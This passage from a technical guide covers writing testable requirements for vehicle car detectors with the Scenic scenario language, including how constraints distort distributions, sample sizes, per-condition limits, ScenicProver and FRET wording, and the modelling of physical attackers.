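The line seems to concern distance only. To see what it does to the weather, leave aside `require lead in street` for the moment, so that distance is uniform between 10 and 100 m. A dry run always passes. A rainy run passes if the car is within 30 m, which has probability 20/90. The share of runs that survive is

$$Z = 0.7 + 0.3 \times \frac{20}{90} \approx 0.767,$$

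and the share of rain among them is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 20/90}{0.767} \approx 8.7\%.$$

The program still gives rain a weight of 0.3, but fewer than one scene in eleven is rainy. This shift alone can determine whether a detector that is weaker in rain passes. The share of scenes with a car within 30 m also rises from 22% to 29%.

There are two ways to keep rain at 30%. The author can raise its weight to about 0.659, so that the right share is left after the discards. This works, but the text then contains a number that nobody would recognise as the frequency of rain, and it becomes wrong as soon as someone edits the constraint. It is better to avoid the constraint and choose the weather together with its greatest distance:

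```
case = Discrete({('dry', 100): 0.7, ('rain', 30): 0.3})
param weather = case[0]
gap = Range(10, case[1])
```

Here no run breaks a condition on rain, so the weights remain frequencies.

The constraint that the car ahead must be on the same road also changes the distribution of distances. Suppose every road on the map is straight and 200 m long. An ego vehicle near the end of the road has no room for a car 100 m ahead, so long distances fail the constraint more often than short ones. Ignoring the length of the cars, a distance $g$ satisfies the constraint with probability $(200-g)/200$. As a result, 42% of cars are more than 55 m away, compared with 50% under the plain `Range`. This constraint alone does not change the probability of rain, because road length is independent of the weather. But with both constraints in the program, the probability of rain is 10.6%, compared with 8.7% under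 the other constraint alone, because the accepted distances are shorter. The effects of several constraints therefore cannot simply be added up, and calculating them by hand is impractical on a real map. The practical remedy is to generate about 10,000 scenes and state the resulting frequencies beside the program.

### Soft constraints

To make a condition B hold in most scenes, an author can write a soft constraint, `require[p] B`. Scenic enforces B with probability $p$ and otherwise ignores it. According to the *Statements Reference* and Fremont et al., B then holds with probability at least $p$. Whether this is true depends on when Scenic makes the random choice to enforce or ignore B.

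Take $p = 0.9$ and a condition that is true in a share $q = 0.1$ of unconstrained runs. If Scenic tosses the coin once and then keeps drawing until a run passes, B is certain in 90% of scenes and has its natural frequency in the other 10%:

$$p + (1-p)\,q = 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 91\%.$$

If Scenic tosses the coin again for every run it draws, a run in which B is true always passes. A run in which B is false passes only when the coin switches the constraint off, but there are nine times as many such runs. The share of scenes with B is then

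$$\frac{q}{pq + (1-p)} = \frac{0.1}{0.09 + 0.1} \approx 53\%.$$

The formal appendix of the 2020 paper supports the lower figure. One rule enforces B with probability $p$, and another skips it with probability $1-p$. The toss is a step of the run, so discarding the run also discards the toss. This definition gives B a probability of at least $p$ only if $q$ is at least $p/(1+p)$, which is about 47% for $p = 0.9$, although Fremont and colleagues write that it "clearly ensures" that probability.

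The tool's documentation supports the higher figure. According to Scenic's *Scene Generation*, Scenic first decides which of the user's constraints to enforce for the coming scene. It then draws all random values and checks the constraints. If one fails, Scenic draws and checks again without repeating the first step. It therefore keeps the result of the coin flip until a scene passes, so "at least $p$" is correct. The documentation of Scenic 2 describes the same first step.

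A tool that follows its documentation therefore departs from the published semantics, and in this case does what authors expect. An approver can check how an installed version behaves in a minute by drawing `x = Range(0, 1)`, imposing `require[0.9] x < 0.1` and generating 10,000 scenes. About 9,100 will have $x$ below 0.1 if the tool tosses once per scene, and about 5,260 if it tosses once per run.

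The two readings differ little for conditions that are usually true. The constraint on rain and distance holds in 76.7% of runs, and as a soft constraint with $p = 0.9$ it would hold in 97.7% of scenes under the documented procedure and 97.0% on the formal reading. The readings differ more for rare conditions, where authors most need soft constraints. They also differ when soft constraints contradict each other. If a program contains `require[0.5] A` and `require[0.5] not A`, the documented procedure enforces both for a quarter of the scenes and can't find any scene that passes. On the formal reading, Scenic discards the contradictory tosses and continues sampling.

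Fremont and colleagues recommend soft constraints for training sets, for example to make at least 90% of images show a car on the right side of the road. This is sensible because a training set needs enough examples of a given kind, and their exact share matters less. A requirement that specifies a failure rate needs the exact share, so its author should set that share with weights in a `Discrete` distribution.

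### What the text does not show

Scenic imposes some constraints that the program does not state. Under the 2020 rules, every object must lie within the workspace, be visible from the ego vehicle and not overlap another object. Importing a Scenic module also brings in its objects and constraints, so a single `import` line may add a car to every scene.

The command that starts the program can also change the distribution. With the option `--param weather rain`, every scene is rainy, whatever weights the program contains. The program reads the weather from `globalParameters`, so its constraints still apply to the new value. The option `--model` replaces the world model. The function `conditionOn` in Scenic's programming interface fixes objects or parameters from outside the program, and the documentation warns that it changes the distribution without checking the result. A requirement should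 therefore include the full command and any script that calls Scenic.

The map file determines which bends, slopes and junctions can occur, and it may contain errors. Fremont and colleagues had no proper map of the world of *Grand Theft Auto V*, so they derived one from an overhead image. Some of the resulting scenes had cars on pavements or central reservations, and they removed those images by hand. The distribution of their test images therefore depended on human judgement as well as the program, and nobody could reproduce it from the program alone. A test laboratory that has to remove images in this way should write its removal rule into the program as a constraint or correct the map.

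Then there is the version of the language. Scenic's release notes list several changes that affect distributions:

| Feature | Earlier | Scenic 3 | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | The ego vehicle must see every object | No such constraint by default | Distant and hidden cars appear in scenes |
| Obstructed view | Other objects never block the view | Ray tracing checks what blocks it | `require ego can see lead` discards more scenes |
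| Containment | The corners of an object must lie in the region | The whole object must lie in it | A car whose side cuts across the inner kerb of a tight bend no longer passes |
| `left of` an object | Ignores the width of that object | Takes it into account | Next to a car 1.8 m wide, the new car stands 0.9 m further away |
| Rejected simulation | Up to 100 tries from the same scene | One try, then a new scene | Scenes that often lead to rejection become rarer |
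| `(8, 20)` | A uniform distribution, before version 2.0 | A pair of numbers | A random value becomes a constant |

For the running example, the removal of the visibility constraint matters most. In the *Grand Theft Auto V* library of the 2020 paper, a car has a view distance of 30 m, and under the rules of that time, a second car counts as visible if any part of it lies within this range. On a straight road, a car 4.5 m long is therefore visible up to 32.25 m away, measured between centres, and Scenic discards everything beyond. A program with `Range(10, 100)` could never have produced a car at 50 m under those rules, but it can under the Scenic 3 default. The constraint on rain and distance lowers the share of rain from 30% to about 28% if Scenic has already removed the distant cars, and to 8.7% if it hasn't.

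A world model can turn the visibility constraint back on, as the library in the three-line example does. Someone writing a detector test probably wants such a constraint, since a camera can't be expected to detect a car completely hidden behind a lorry. In Scenic 3, `ego can see lead` casts rays and checks whether any of them reaches the car. The user can set the number of rays, so the density of the rays is part of the test's definition. With few rays, Scenic may miss a car that shows only a narrow strip of its side, which removes the hardest cases from the test.

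The number of tries allowed per scene also affects the distribution, but is easier to overlook. Suppose half of all starting scenes always lead to an accepted simulation, while the other half do so in one try out of ten, depending on what the agents do. With one try per scene, the difficult half supplies 9% of the accepted simulations. With up to 100 tries, it supplies almost 50%. The two defaults therefore produce very different test sets from the same program. The single try is closer to the distribution defined by discarding rejected simulations and renormalizing.

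Strictly speaking, a program that creates objects cannot run unchanged under both the old and the new rules, because Scenic 3 demands the word `new` and the older grammar doesn't have it. The error message at least alerts the author. But someone who merely inserts `new` everywhere has repaired the syntax and may still have changed the distribution. Lines that create no objects give no warning at all. A program in the appendix of the 2020 paper sets the time of day, in minutes, with

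```
param time = (8, 20) * 60
```

In the earliest versions, this expression meant a random time between 8 am and 8 pm. Since version 2.0, Scenic has treated brackets as Python does, so the expression repeats the pair 60 times and gives the scene a list of 120 numbers, alternating between 8 and 20. Scenic raises no error, because a global parameter may have any value, and the effect of the list depends on the simulator.

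Within a major version the risk is smaller, but the project promises only that older programs should still work, not that they will define the same distribution. The requirement should therefore include the exact version number.

### Rejection sampling and pruning

Scenic produces scenes by rejection sampling. It draws a complete scene with the constraints ignored, checks them and starts again if one fails. (A search tool can supply some of the values, the external parameters, and these need not follow a fixed distribution.) The method gives exactly the distribution defined above. A run $\omega$ that satisfies the constraints becomes the result of the $k$-th try if the first $k-1$ tries fail and the next one yields $\omega$. Adding up over all $k$ gives

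$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} (1-Z)^{k-1}\, p(\omega) = \frac{p(\omega)}{Z}.$$

Sampling this way takes extra time, because Scenic needs an average of $1/Z$ tries per scene. The running example with both constraints needs fewer than two on straight roads of 200 m. Fremont and colleagues report that all the reasonable programs they tried needed at most several hundred tries, which took a few seconds.

If $Z$ is very small, the search may take too long, and Scenic's `generate` function stops with an error after 2,000 failed tries by default. With one acceptable run in a thousand, this happens in 13.5% of searches, and the test script has to handle the error. For a program with only hard constraints, the script can start another search without changing the distribution. With a soft constraint, restarting tosses the coin again, which disproportionately discards tosses that led to a difficult search.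 For $p = 0.9$ and a condition B that is true in one run in a thousand, the share of scenes with B falls to 88.6%, below the required 90%.

Pruning saves time by excluding invalid scenes before Scenic draws them. A car 1.8 m wide cannot fit on the road if its centre is less than 0.9 m from the edge, so Scenic need not draw such positions. On a road 7 m wide, this removes 26% of the surface. Other pruning rules use the direction of the road, its width or the time available. If a car has to reach a junction within 10 seconds and can drive at most 15 m/s, it must start within 150 m of the junction. In the experiments of Fremont and colleagues, pruning could reduce the number of tries by a factor of three or more.

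Pruning is sound if it removes only runs that would have failed anyway. Suppose the removed runs make up a share $d$ of all runs. The density of every other run rises from $p(\omega)$ to $p(\omega)/(1-d)$, and the chance that a try succeeds rises from $Z$ to $Z/(1-d)$. The density of a successful run is the ratio of the two, which is still $p(\omega)/Z$, so pruning reduces the expected number of tries without changing the distribution.

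This argument assumes that the remaining runs keep their relative weights. Suppose a program picks one of two roads with equal probability and then a position on it. Half of the positions on the narrow road fail, and none on the wide road do. By definition, the narrow road should then appear in one third of scenes. If a tool removed the failing positions on each road separately and then picked a road with equal probability, the narrow road would appear in half of them. Fremont and colleagues describe their pruning for a position that is uniform in a region, and the proof carries over only if that region is fixed. The running example picks its road at random, so this error could occur in it. An approver can test for the error by comparing how often each road appears with and without pruning.

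### How formal the definition is

Vin et al. call Scenic a "precise yet readable formalism" in their paper on Scenic 3. This is largely justified for programs without behaviours. The appendix of the 2020 paper gives mathematical rules for creating objects, for each specifier and operator, and for constraints. It does not spell out ordinary operations such as arithmetic, which it takes from standard programming languages. But the rules are for human readers and do not have to pass an automated check against the tool, which is how the discrepancy over soft constraints could arise. They also predate Scenic 3, so they describe flat scenes in which nothing blocks the view.

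The definition is looser for behaviour over time. The 2020 paper describes in prose what Scenic does at each time step, and it treats the simulator's physics as an unknown function. *ScenicProver* adds that a behaviour can contain arbitrary Python code, which can read or change anything in the simulated world. No general method can determine from the text what such code will do.

*ScenicProver* deals with this by restricting the code for the vehicle under test. Each component has declared inputs, outputs and internal state, and users can supply proofs about it in Lean 4, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof. But Vin and colleagues deliberately leave open how the world around the vehicle changes from one time step to the next, and assume only that someone can simulate it. Only a fragment of the Scenic language without loops appears to have a semantics in Lean. That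 excludes even the simplified `FollowLaneBehavior` in the 2020 paper, which is an endless loop.

If a requirement covers only single images, deleting `with behavior FollowLaneBehavior` from both cars avoids most of these difficulties. The distribution of starting scenes stays the same, and the written rules are most complete for the part of the program that remains.

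## Writing a measurable requirement for ordinary conditions

A scenario program defines which scenes the requirement covers and how often each kind occurs. The requirement must also state how well the detector must perform. It can call for success in every scene the program can produce, or in a stated share of scenes. Both forms suit ordinary conditions, where nobody picks scenes to make the detector fail.

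### Every scene or almost every scene

The universal form of the requirement is

$$S \text{ satisfies } \varphi \text{ in } e \quad \text{for every } e \in \operatorname{supp}(E),$$

where $\operatorname{supp}(E)$ is the support of the program. The probabilistic form is

$$\Pr_{e \sim E}\,[\,S \text{ satisfies } \varphi \text{ in } e\,] \ge p, \quad \text{shown at confidence } c.$$

If a test has 95% confidence, a detector whose true success rate is below $p$ has at most a 5% chance of passing it.

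A supplier who signs the universal form is in breach as soon as anyone produces a single scene from the program's support in which the detector misses the car, however little weight the program gives that scene. The noise from `mutate lead by 0.2` is unbounded, so the support of the running example strictly speaking includes cars standing sideways across the lane. Such scenes are harmless in a probabilistic requirement because they practically never occur, but under a universal requirement the detector must detect the car correctly in all of them. The author of a universal requirement should therefore replace the noise with a `Range`.

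Black-box testing, in which the tester only feeds images to the detector and looks at its output, can show that a detector violates a universal requirement but normally can't show that it meets one. Suppose a detector misses every dark van between 97 and 98 m away in rain. If one car in a hundred is a dark van, and distance and rain are distributed as in the running example, about one scene in 30,000 is of this kind. A test with 2,995 scenes has a 90% chance of containing none, in which case the detector passes every scene even though it violates the requirement. Testing more scenes reduces this risk but never removes it, because there are infinitely many possible scenes.

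Tests are enough only if the support is finite, the laboratory tests every scene in it, and the same scene always gives the same result. Otherwise, someone has to prove something about how the detector works internally. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, note that such proofs work only for networks of modest size and that realistic sensors are hard to model.

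The probabilistic form is testable, but the supplier promises less. If dark vans make up 1% of the cars ahead, a detector that misses all of them and nothing else has a miss rate of exactly 1%. It meets the limit even though it never works for a driver behind a dark van.

### How many scenes a test needs

The calculation is short if the detector makes no mistakes. A detector with success rate $p$ gets $n$ independent scenes right with probability $p^n$. For confidence $c$, this probability must be at most $1-c$, so

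$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln p}.$$

For a success rate of 99% at 95% confidence, $n$ is 299. For 99.9% at the same confidence, it is 2,995, so allowing a tenth of the failure rate takes about ten times as many scenes. Raising the confidence adds fewer scenes. A 99% success rate at 99.9% confidence takes 688.

A test that allows no misses is hard on good detectors. One with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, gets through 299 scenes without a miss only 22% of the time. It is usually better to draw more scenes and allow a few misses. The Clopper-Pearson bound then gives the highest miss rate $u$ that is still compatible with $k$ misses in $n$ scenes:

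$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} u^i (1-u)^{n-i} = 1-c.$$

With 4 misses in 1,000 scenes, $u$ is 0.91% at 95% confidence, and the detector passes. With 5 misses, $u$ is 1.05%, and the detector fails, although it missed only 0.5% of the cars. A detector whose true miss rate is 0.5% passes this test 44% of the time. To give that detector a 90% chance of passing, the laboratory needs about 2,550 scenes and can allow up to 17 misses.

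*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes the Clopper-Pearson method as exact but often conservative, meaning its intervals tend to be wider than necessary. That is acceptable in a safety requirement. The common textbook interval, which adds a multiple of the estimated standard error to the observed rate, is worse here. After no misses in 20 scenes, the estimated standard error is zero, so this method would give a miss rate of exactly zero.

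The requirement should fix the number of scenes in advance. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval for a fixed number of samples, but shows that its guarantee fails if the tester checks the interval after every sample and stops once it is narrow enough. Repeating the whole test has a similar effect. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% passes the 299-scene test 5% of the time. If the supplier can try five times with fresh scenes and submit the best result, that chance rises to 22%.

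All these figures are valid only if the scenes are independent. Scenic draws scenes independently, but 299 frames from one simulated drive show much the same car in the same weather and may contain little more information than a single scene.

### How the share of rain decides the verdict

Take a detector that misses 0.1% of cars in dry weather and 5% in rain (again, invented figures). Under the intended 30% of rain, its miss rate is

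$$0.7 \times 0.1\% + 0.3 \times 5\% = 1.57\%,$$

and it fails the 1% limit. Now add the line `require weather == 'dry' or gap < 30`, which lowers the share of rain to 8.7%. If the miss rate in each kind of weather stays the same, the overall rate becomes

$$0.913 \times 0.1\% + 0.087 \times 5\% = 0.53\%,$$

and the detector passes, although the program still gives rain a weight of 0.3. In practice the miss rate in rain would probably fall as well, because the constraint removes the distant cars, and the result would flatter the detector even more. The verdict changes at 18.4% rain. More test scenes would not help, since they only measure the wrong average more precisely.

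Fremont and colleagues gave an early demonstration that one detector can get quite different scores from different programs. They trained SqueezeDet on 4,000 images from general programs with one to four cars, then tested it under three sets of conditions in *Grand Theft Auto V*:

| Test program | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Generic: default mixture of times and weather | 83.1% | 92.6% |
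| Good conditions: noon, sunny | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Bad conditions: midnight, rain | 72.8% | 92.8% |

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a real car, and recall is the share of real cars that it finds. Precision was about 13 points lower in bad conditions than in good ones. The generic score was closer to the score for good conditions, so it did not show most of this drop. The generic program's default weather included less rain than sunshine, and the training images came from the same mixture. Fremont and colleagues suggested this as a possible reason for the detector's weakness in bad conditions.

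The detector and the game are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. The experiment also changed the time of day and the weather together, so it can't separate the effect of rain from that of darkness. Recall was almost the same in bad conditions as in generic ones, and with about 500 cars in the generic test set, differences of a point or two could be chance. A requirement that limits only misses, like the running example, would therefore not have revealed the problem. Such a requirement also needs a limit on false or badly placed boxes.

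### A separate limit for each condition

If $a$ is the miss rate in dry weather, $b$ the miss rate in rain and $r$ the share of rain, then

$$(1-r)\,a + r\,b \le \max(a, b)$$

for every $r$ between 0 and 1. A requirement that limits $a$ and $b$ separately to 1% therefore guarantees an average of at most 1%, whatever the climate. The detector above passes in dry weather and fails in rain, and nobody can reverse that verdict by changing the weight of rain.

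The limits for rain and dry weather need not be equal. Suppose the buyer can accept 2% in rain and asks for 0.5% in dry weather. If $r$ is the share of rain, the average is at most $0.5\% + 1.5\% \times r$. That is 0.95% with 30% rain, and it stays within 1% as long as $r$ is no more than one third. If the manufacturer later sells the car in a wetter region, it can reuse the test results and only has to recalculate the average.

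With a separate limit for each condition, the result no longer depends on how the program weights the conditions against each other, but it still depends on the weights within each one. The constraint on distance would still make the rain test easier, because it leaves only cars within 30 m. The requirement should therefore set separate limits for the properties that are likely to matter most, such as rain, distance and low sun, and leave the rest to the program's weights. Each added condition needs its own few hundred or few thousand scenes and gives a good detector another chance to fail. If the detector has a 90% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has only a 12% chance of passing them all.

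When a detector must pass every test, the individual tests don't need a higher confidence level. To be accepted, a detector that breaks at least one limit must pass the test for that limit, and at 95% confidence it does so at most 5% of the time. The other tests can only lower that chance.

If a laboratory draws exactly 700 dry and 300 rainy scenes, it should not apply the formula above to the combined total. According to *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities* (2014), one-sided Clopper-Pearson bounds are not always valid for an average of unequal success rates, which is what fixed quotas produce. The laboratory can either let the program draw the weather for every scene or evaluate dry and rainy scenes separately.

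### Combining tests with proofs in ScenicProver

*ScenicProver* (Vin et al., 2025, revised 2026) lets engineers argue that a system works in the conditions they already understand, so that they spend simulation time only on the others. It writes obligations as assume-guarantee contracts. A contract is a pair $(A, G)$, where $A$ is what the component may assume and $G$ is what it must then guarantee. In the braking example, if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide, the radar must report the distance to within 0.1 m. A Scenic program supplies the environment.

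The tool accepts tests, proofs and assumptions as evidence. Tests provide a one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound from a fixed number of simulations. A proof that passes Lean's check counts as probability 1, whatever the distribution. An assumption has the probability and confidence that the user enters, for example from a manufacturer's data sheet.

If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least $p_1$ and $p_2$, the probability that both hold is at least $p_1 + p_2 - 1$, because in the worst case their failures never coincide. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the confidence in this combined bound is $c_1 c_2$. The confidence falls, unlike with fixed limits, because the tool calculates the two bounds from the data and both must be correct.

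The weak merge rule joins two contracts that cover different conditions. If the first holds with probability at least $p_1$ when its assumption $A_1$ is true, and the second with probability at least $p_2$ when $A_1$ is false, the merged contract holds with probability at least

$$p_1 \Pr(A_1) + p_2\,(1 - \Pr(A_1)).$$

The merged contract is weaker than its parts, because only one of the two guarantees has to hold when at least one of the assumptions does. In practice the tool requires a proof of the first contract, so $p_1 = 1$. It draws scenes from the program and counts those that satisfy $A_1$ as successes without simulating them. It simulates the others and applies the Clopper-Pearson formula to the total. This saves time only if $A_1$ can be checked from the starting scene, as is possible for the weather or the width of a car.

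In the braking case, the car takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. If two readings are within 0.1 m of the truth, so is the median, so no test is needed where the radar and the laser are both guaranteed to be that accurate. According to Vin and colleagues, this is true in 35% of the scenes, so all simulations could go to the other 65%. After 8 hours, the tool could guarantee with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance with probability 94.59%. Testing perception over the whole environment for the same time gave 91.55% at the same confidence.

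Both totals assume, at 99.9% confidence, that the brakes work as specified with probability 99%. The bounds for the perception system alone are 95.59% and 92.55%, and the brake assumption lowers each by one percentage point. The confidence in each total is 99.8%, the product of the 99.9% confidences for perception and brakes.

The tool's logs give some reason to doubt the size of the gain. Without the proof, 220 of 3,594 completed simulations broke the perception contract, or 6.1%. With it, the figure was 197 of 5,519 scenes, or 3.6%, counting every scene covered by the proof as a success. Both analyses sampled the same program, so the two rates should be about equal, and the difference is far too large to be chance. About 2.5 of the 3 points gained come from this difference in failure rates, and about half a point comes from the larger sample. The rates would be consistent if the perception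 system had failed in 7 or 8% of the scenes covered by the proof when the first analysis simulated them. Perhaps the simulated sensor errors were sometimes larger than the proof assumes, but the logs do not show the cause. An approver should therefore ask for a few hundred simulations of the scenes that a proof supposedly covers.

Vin and colleagues acknowledge that the case is simplified. The sensors are formulas that add errors to the true distance, with no camera image or neural network. The analysis assumes an accurate speedometer. Both cars have a top speed of 5.4, or 19 km/h if the unit is metres per second. The guarantee applies to the simulated system, and the paper leaves the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

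A simulated drone flies along a wall in wind. It must stay at least 1 m from the wall and the floor, and move closer to either surface when far from it. A proof covers the 53% of scenes with good satellite reception and moderate wind. After 8 hours, the bound was 99.81% with the proof and 99.61% without it, both at 99.9% confidence.

The logs contain no failures, so the formula for tests without failures reproduces both results. Testing alone completed 1,752 simulations, and $0.001^{1/1752}$ is 99.61%. With the proof, the tool completed 1,738 simulations but could count 3,718 scenes, and $0.001^{1/3718}$ is 99.81%. The improvement comes entirely from scenes that nobody simulated. The proof for those scenes depends on assumed error limits for the position sensors and for the drone's response to commands, which a manufacturer would have to establish separately.

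This method is of little use for a camera detector that has no guarantee, because the laboratory has to test every scene. It is more useful for a whole vehicle in which other sensors can compensate for the camera. Proofs may also become quicker to write. The braking proofs took significant time to write by hand, whereas the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. Lean checks proofs the same way whether a person or an AI wrote them.

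### Wording a probability precisely

A limit for rain can go wrong in an English sentence. Compare these two versions:

> With probability at least 98%, the following holds: if it rains, the detector finds the car.

> If it rains, the detector finds the car with probability at least 98%.

The detector from the example misses 5% of cars in rain, and it rains in 30% of scenes, so it breaks "if it rains, the detector finds the car" in 1.5% of all scenes. It satisfies the sentence that begins with the probability, at 98.5%, because every dry scene counts as a success, but it fails the sentence that begins with the rain, at 95%. Putting the probability first makes the requirement weaker as the condition gets rarer. If it rained in only 2% of scenes, a detector that never found a car in rain would still comply. ScenicProver's definition has the same property, since a run that breaks a contract's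 assumption counts as satisfying the contract.

Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, dealt with this problem when they extended FRET, a requirements tool from NASA. Engineers write restricted English sentences in FRET, with separate fields for the condition, the component, the timing and so on, and the tool translates them into temporal logic. The new version adds a field for probability. Mavridou and colleagues considered placing it at the start of the sentence but rejected this because of the vacuous successes just described. They put it after "shall", where it applies only to the timing and the response. In this form, the limit for rain reads:

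```
whenever rain & carAhead the Detector shall
with probability >= 0.98 at the next timepoint satisfy carFound
```

The tool can express 313 of the 370 probabilistic requirements that the team collected from the literature and public repositories. Most of the others need time limits that FRET does not support, such as "between 0.5 and 2 time units". The tool can also express all of a further 21 requirements from the research centre of the aerospace group RTX, for a perception system in aircraft that taxi, take off and land autonomously. The system combines conventional sensors with neural networks and selects one estimate from their outputs. In automatic take-off mode, for example, it must detect an intrusion on the runway at the next time point with probability above 0.99.

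Confirming that the formulas matched what the engineers meant took about 30 hours of discussion over several months. The industrial partner found the tool accessible but noted that conditions and modes need more thought than a beginner would expect. Plain numbers need checking as well. In one published requirement, the English text gives the required probability as "greater than 0.99%", which, taken literally, would accept a system that misses 99 intrusions in 100. The formal version requires a probability of more than 0.9999.

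FRET does not specify which scenes the probability refers to, and its logic permits more than one interpretation. The formula for the rain requirement must hold in every state of the model in which it rains. If a single state represents all rainy scenes, the 98% is an average over them. If each scene has its own state, the detector must reach 98% in each one. A detector that always gives the same output for the same image either finds the car in a given scene or misses it every time, so it would have to succeed in every rainy scene. The requirement's author can avoid this by stating that the probability refers to a scene drawn from the named program, given that it rains.

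### Conditions that change during a drive

Independent scenes are suitable for testing a detector on single images, but a requirement on a whole drive has to allow for conditions that change along the way, such as a shower that starts halfway or a tunnel that the car enters in bright sunshine. Errors can also build up, because a wrong estimate moves the vehicle to a position where the next estimate may be worse.

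Watson and colleagues studied this with TaxiNet, Boeing's neural network for keeping an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. It estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. For each kind of light, they counted how often the network gave each estimate in each position. They combined these frequencies with a model of the controller and the aircraft's movement to produce a Markov chain, a model in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. This let them calculate how likely the aircraft is to stray more than 8 m from the centreline or turn more than 35° away from it.

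The table gives the highest such probability for two stretches of 20 time steps each, provided the aircraft has at least a 90% probability of starting near the centreline and roughly straight.

| Light in the two stretches | Highest probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One model from the pooled images | 30.7% |

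The pooled model overestimates the danger tenfold for an aircraft that taxis only in bright light and greatly underestimates it for one that taxis only in the dark. The argument for separate limits therefore also applies to a system that moves.

If nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance, Watson and colleagues offer a rule that covers every order. It requires a set of starting conditions $\phi$ with two properties. From any start in $\phi$, each stretch leads to an error with probability at most $\varepsilon$. And if no error occurs, the aircraft is again in $\phi$ at the end of the stretch. It then survives each stretch with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, whatever came before, so the probability of an error within $k$ stretches is at most

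$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

Like the maximum of $a$ and $b$, this bound does not depend on how often each condition occurs. For bright light alone, $\varepsilon$ can be 1%, so the bound is 9.6% over ten stretches. For any mixture of bright and dark, Watson and colleagues used an $\varepsilon$ of 30.6%, so the bound is 84% after five stretches, which is hardly useful as a guarantee.

The bound can be far above the true risk. The underlying model is also coarse, with only five ranges for the aircraft's distance from the centreline and three for its heading. Watson and colleagues advise taking the computed probabilities "with a grain of salt". The method is more useful for deciding which conditions to exclude. In their second case, a simulated model racing car, $\varepsilon$ was 74% for tracks made of any segments but 13% for tracks without left turns. A developer could improve the car's performance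 on left turns or remove them from the ODD.

### A complete requirement

The clause below sets out the running example as a testable requirement. Its names, version numbers and limits are examples.

> 1. The archive `car-ahead-day-1.4.zip`, identified by its SHA-256 checksum, defines the test conditions. It contains the scenario program, world model, map, simulator interface and test script. The laboratory runs it with Scenic 3.0.0 and CARLA 0.9.15.
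> 2. The laboratory draws 2,000 scenes with the option `--param weather dry` and 2,000 with `--param weather rain`. The approver chooses the random seed after the supplier has delivered the detector, and keeps it secret until the test ends.
> 3. A box matches a vehicle if the area it shares with the vehicle's true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The detector misses the car ahead if no box labelled "car" matches it. A scene that the simulator or the detector fails to process counts as a miss.
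> 4. The probability of a miss shall be at most 0.5% in dry weather and at most 2% in rain. In each kind of weather, the probability that a scene contains a box matching no vehicle shall be at most 5%.
> 5. The detector meets a limit if the one-sided upper Clopper-Pearson bound at 95% confidence does not exceed it. This allows up to 4 misses in dry weather, 29 misses in rain, and 83 scenes with unmatched boxes in each kind of weather.
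> 6. The laboratory tests each released version once and reports the results of all earlier versions.

The seed is the number from which the software generates its random values. Anyone with the same seed, software and options can reproduce the scenes. A supplier who knew the seed beforehand could train the detector on those scenes, so the approver chooses the seed late.

The detector from the rain example would probably pass the dry-weather test for misses, but it would miss about 100 cars in rain and fail. Any detector whose average miss rate exceeds 0.95% with 30% rain must break at least one of the limits in clause 4, so it passes at most 5% of the time. Testing the detector cannot show whether 30% is the right figure for the intended roads.

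Clause 2 depends on how the author wrote the program. Setting the weather with an option gives the same scenes as selecting the rainy ones if the program draws the weather independently of everything else and has no soft constraints. The version that draws the weather and the greatest distance together, as `case`, doesn't meet the first condition. The option would change the weather to rain but leave `case` unchanged, so 70% of the rainy scenes would have the distance range meant for dry weather. For that version, the author should write one program for each kind of weather and put both in the archive.

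## Writing down what an attacker is allowed to do

The clause at the end of the previous section assumes that nobody is trying to make the detector fail. Rain, light and traffic vary independently of the detector, so a probability distribution can reasonably model them. But someone who sticks a printed sheet on the back of a car to hide it from the cameras of vehicles behind it will look for the spot where the sheet works.

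Suppose the back of the car has 200 positions for such a sticker. In 199 of them the detector always finds the car, and in the other one it never does (invented figures). A scenario program that draws the position with `Uniform` gives a miss rate of 0.5%, so the detector meets a limit of 1%. But an attacker who knows the bad position succeeds every time, and drawing more scenes would only confirm the 0.5%.

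The average is correct for an attacker who picks a position blindly and gets a single try. An attacker who can first test 20 different positions on a car of the same model has a 10% chance of finding the bad one, and one who can test all 200 is certain to find it. An author who samples the attack is therefore assuming something about the attacker's knowledge and patience, probably without meaning to.

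### Sampling nature and minimizing over attacks

A requirement that covers attacks has to treat natural conditions and the attacker's choices differently. Let $e$ be the natural conditions, drawn from the distribution $E$, and let $a$ be an attack from the set $A$ of permitted attacks. The requirement then has a mixed form:

$$\min_{a \in A}\; \Pr_{e \sim E}\,[\,S \text{ satisfies } \varphi \text{ in } (e, a)\,] \ge p$$

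For each attack, the probability averages over weather, light and distance. The minimum then picks the attack that leaves the detector with the lowest success rate, which in the sticker example is zero. (If $A$ is infinite, there may be no single worst attack, and the greatest lower bound replaces the minimum.)

The environmental assumption $E$ states which natural conditions occur and how often. $A$ is part of the threat assumption, which states what an attacker can change, know and choose. The attacks in $A$ have no weights, so a reviewer only needs to check whether $A$ leaves out a feasible attack or includes an absurd one, not how likely each attack is.

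The order of the two operations matters. Take two placements of the sticker:

| Conditions | Share of scenes | Placement A | Placement B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 30% | Car missed | Car found |
| Low sun, no rain | 20% | Car found | Car missed |
| Everything else | 50% | Car found | Car found |

An attacker who must commit to one placement chooses A, and the detector still succeeds in 70% of scenes. An attacker who can choose after seeing the conditions uses A in rain and B in low sun, which leaves 50%. The mixed form above gives 70%. The 50% comes from moving the choice of attack inside the probability:

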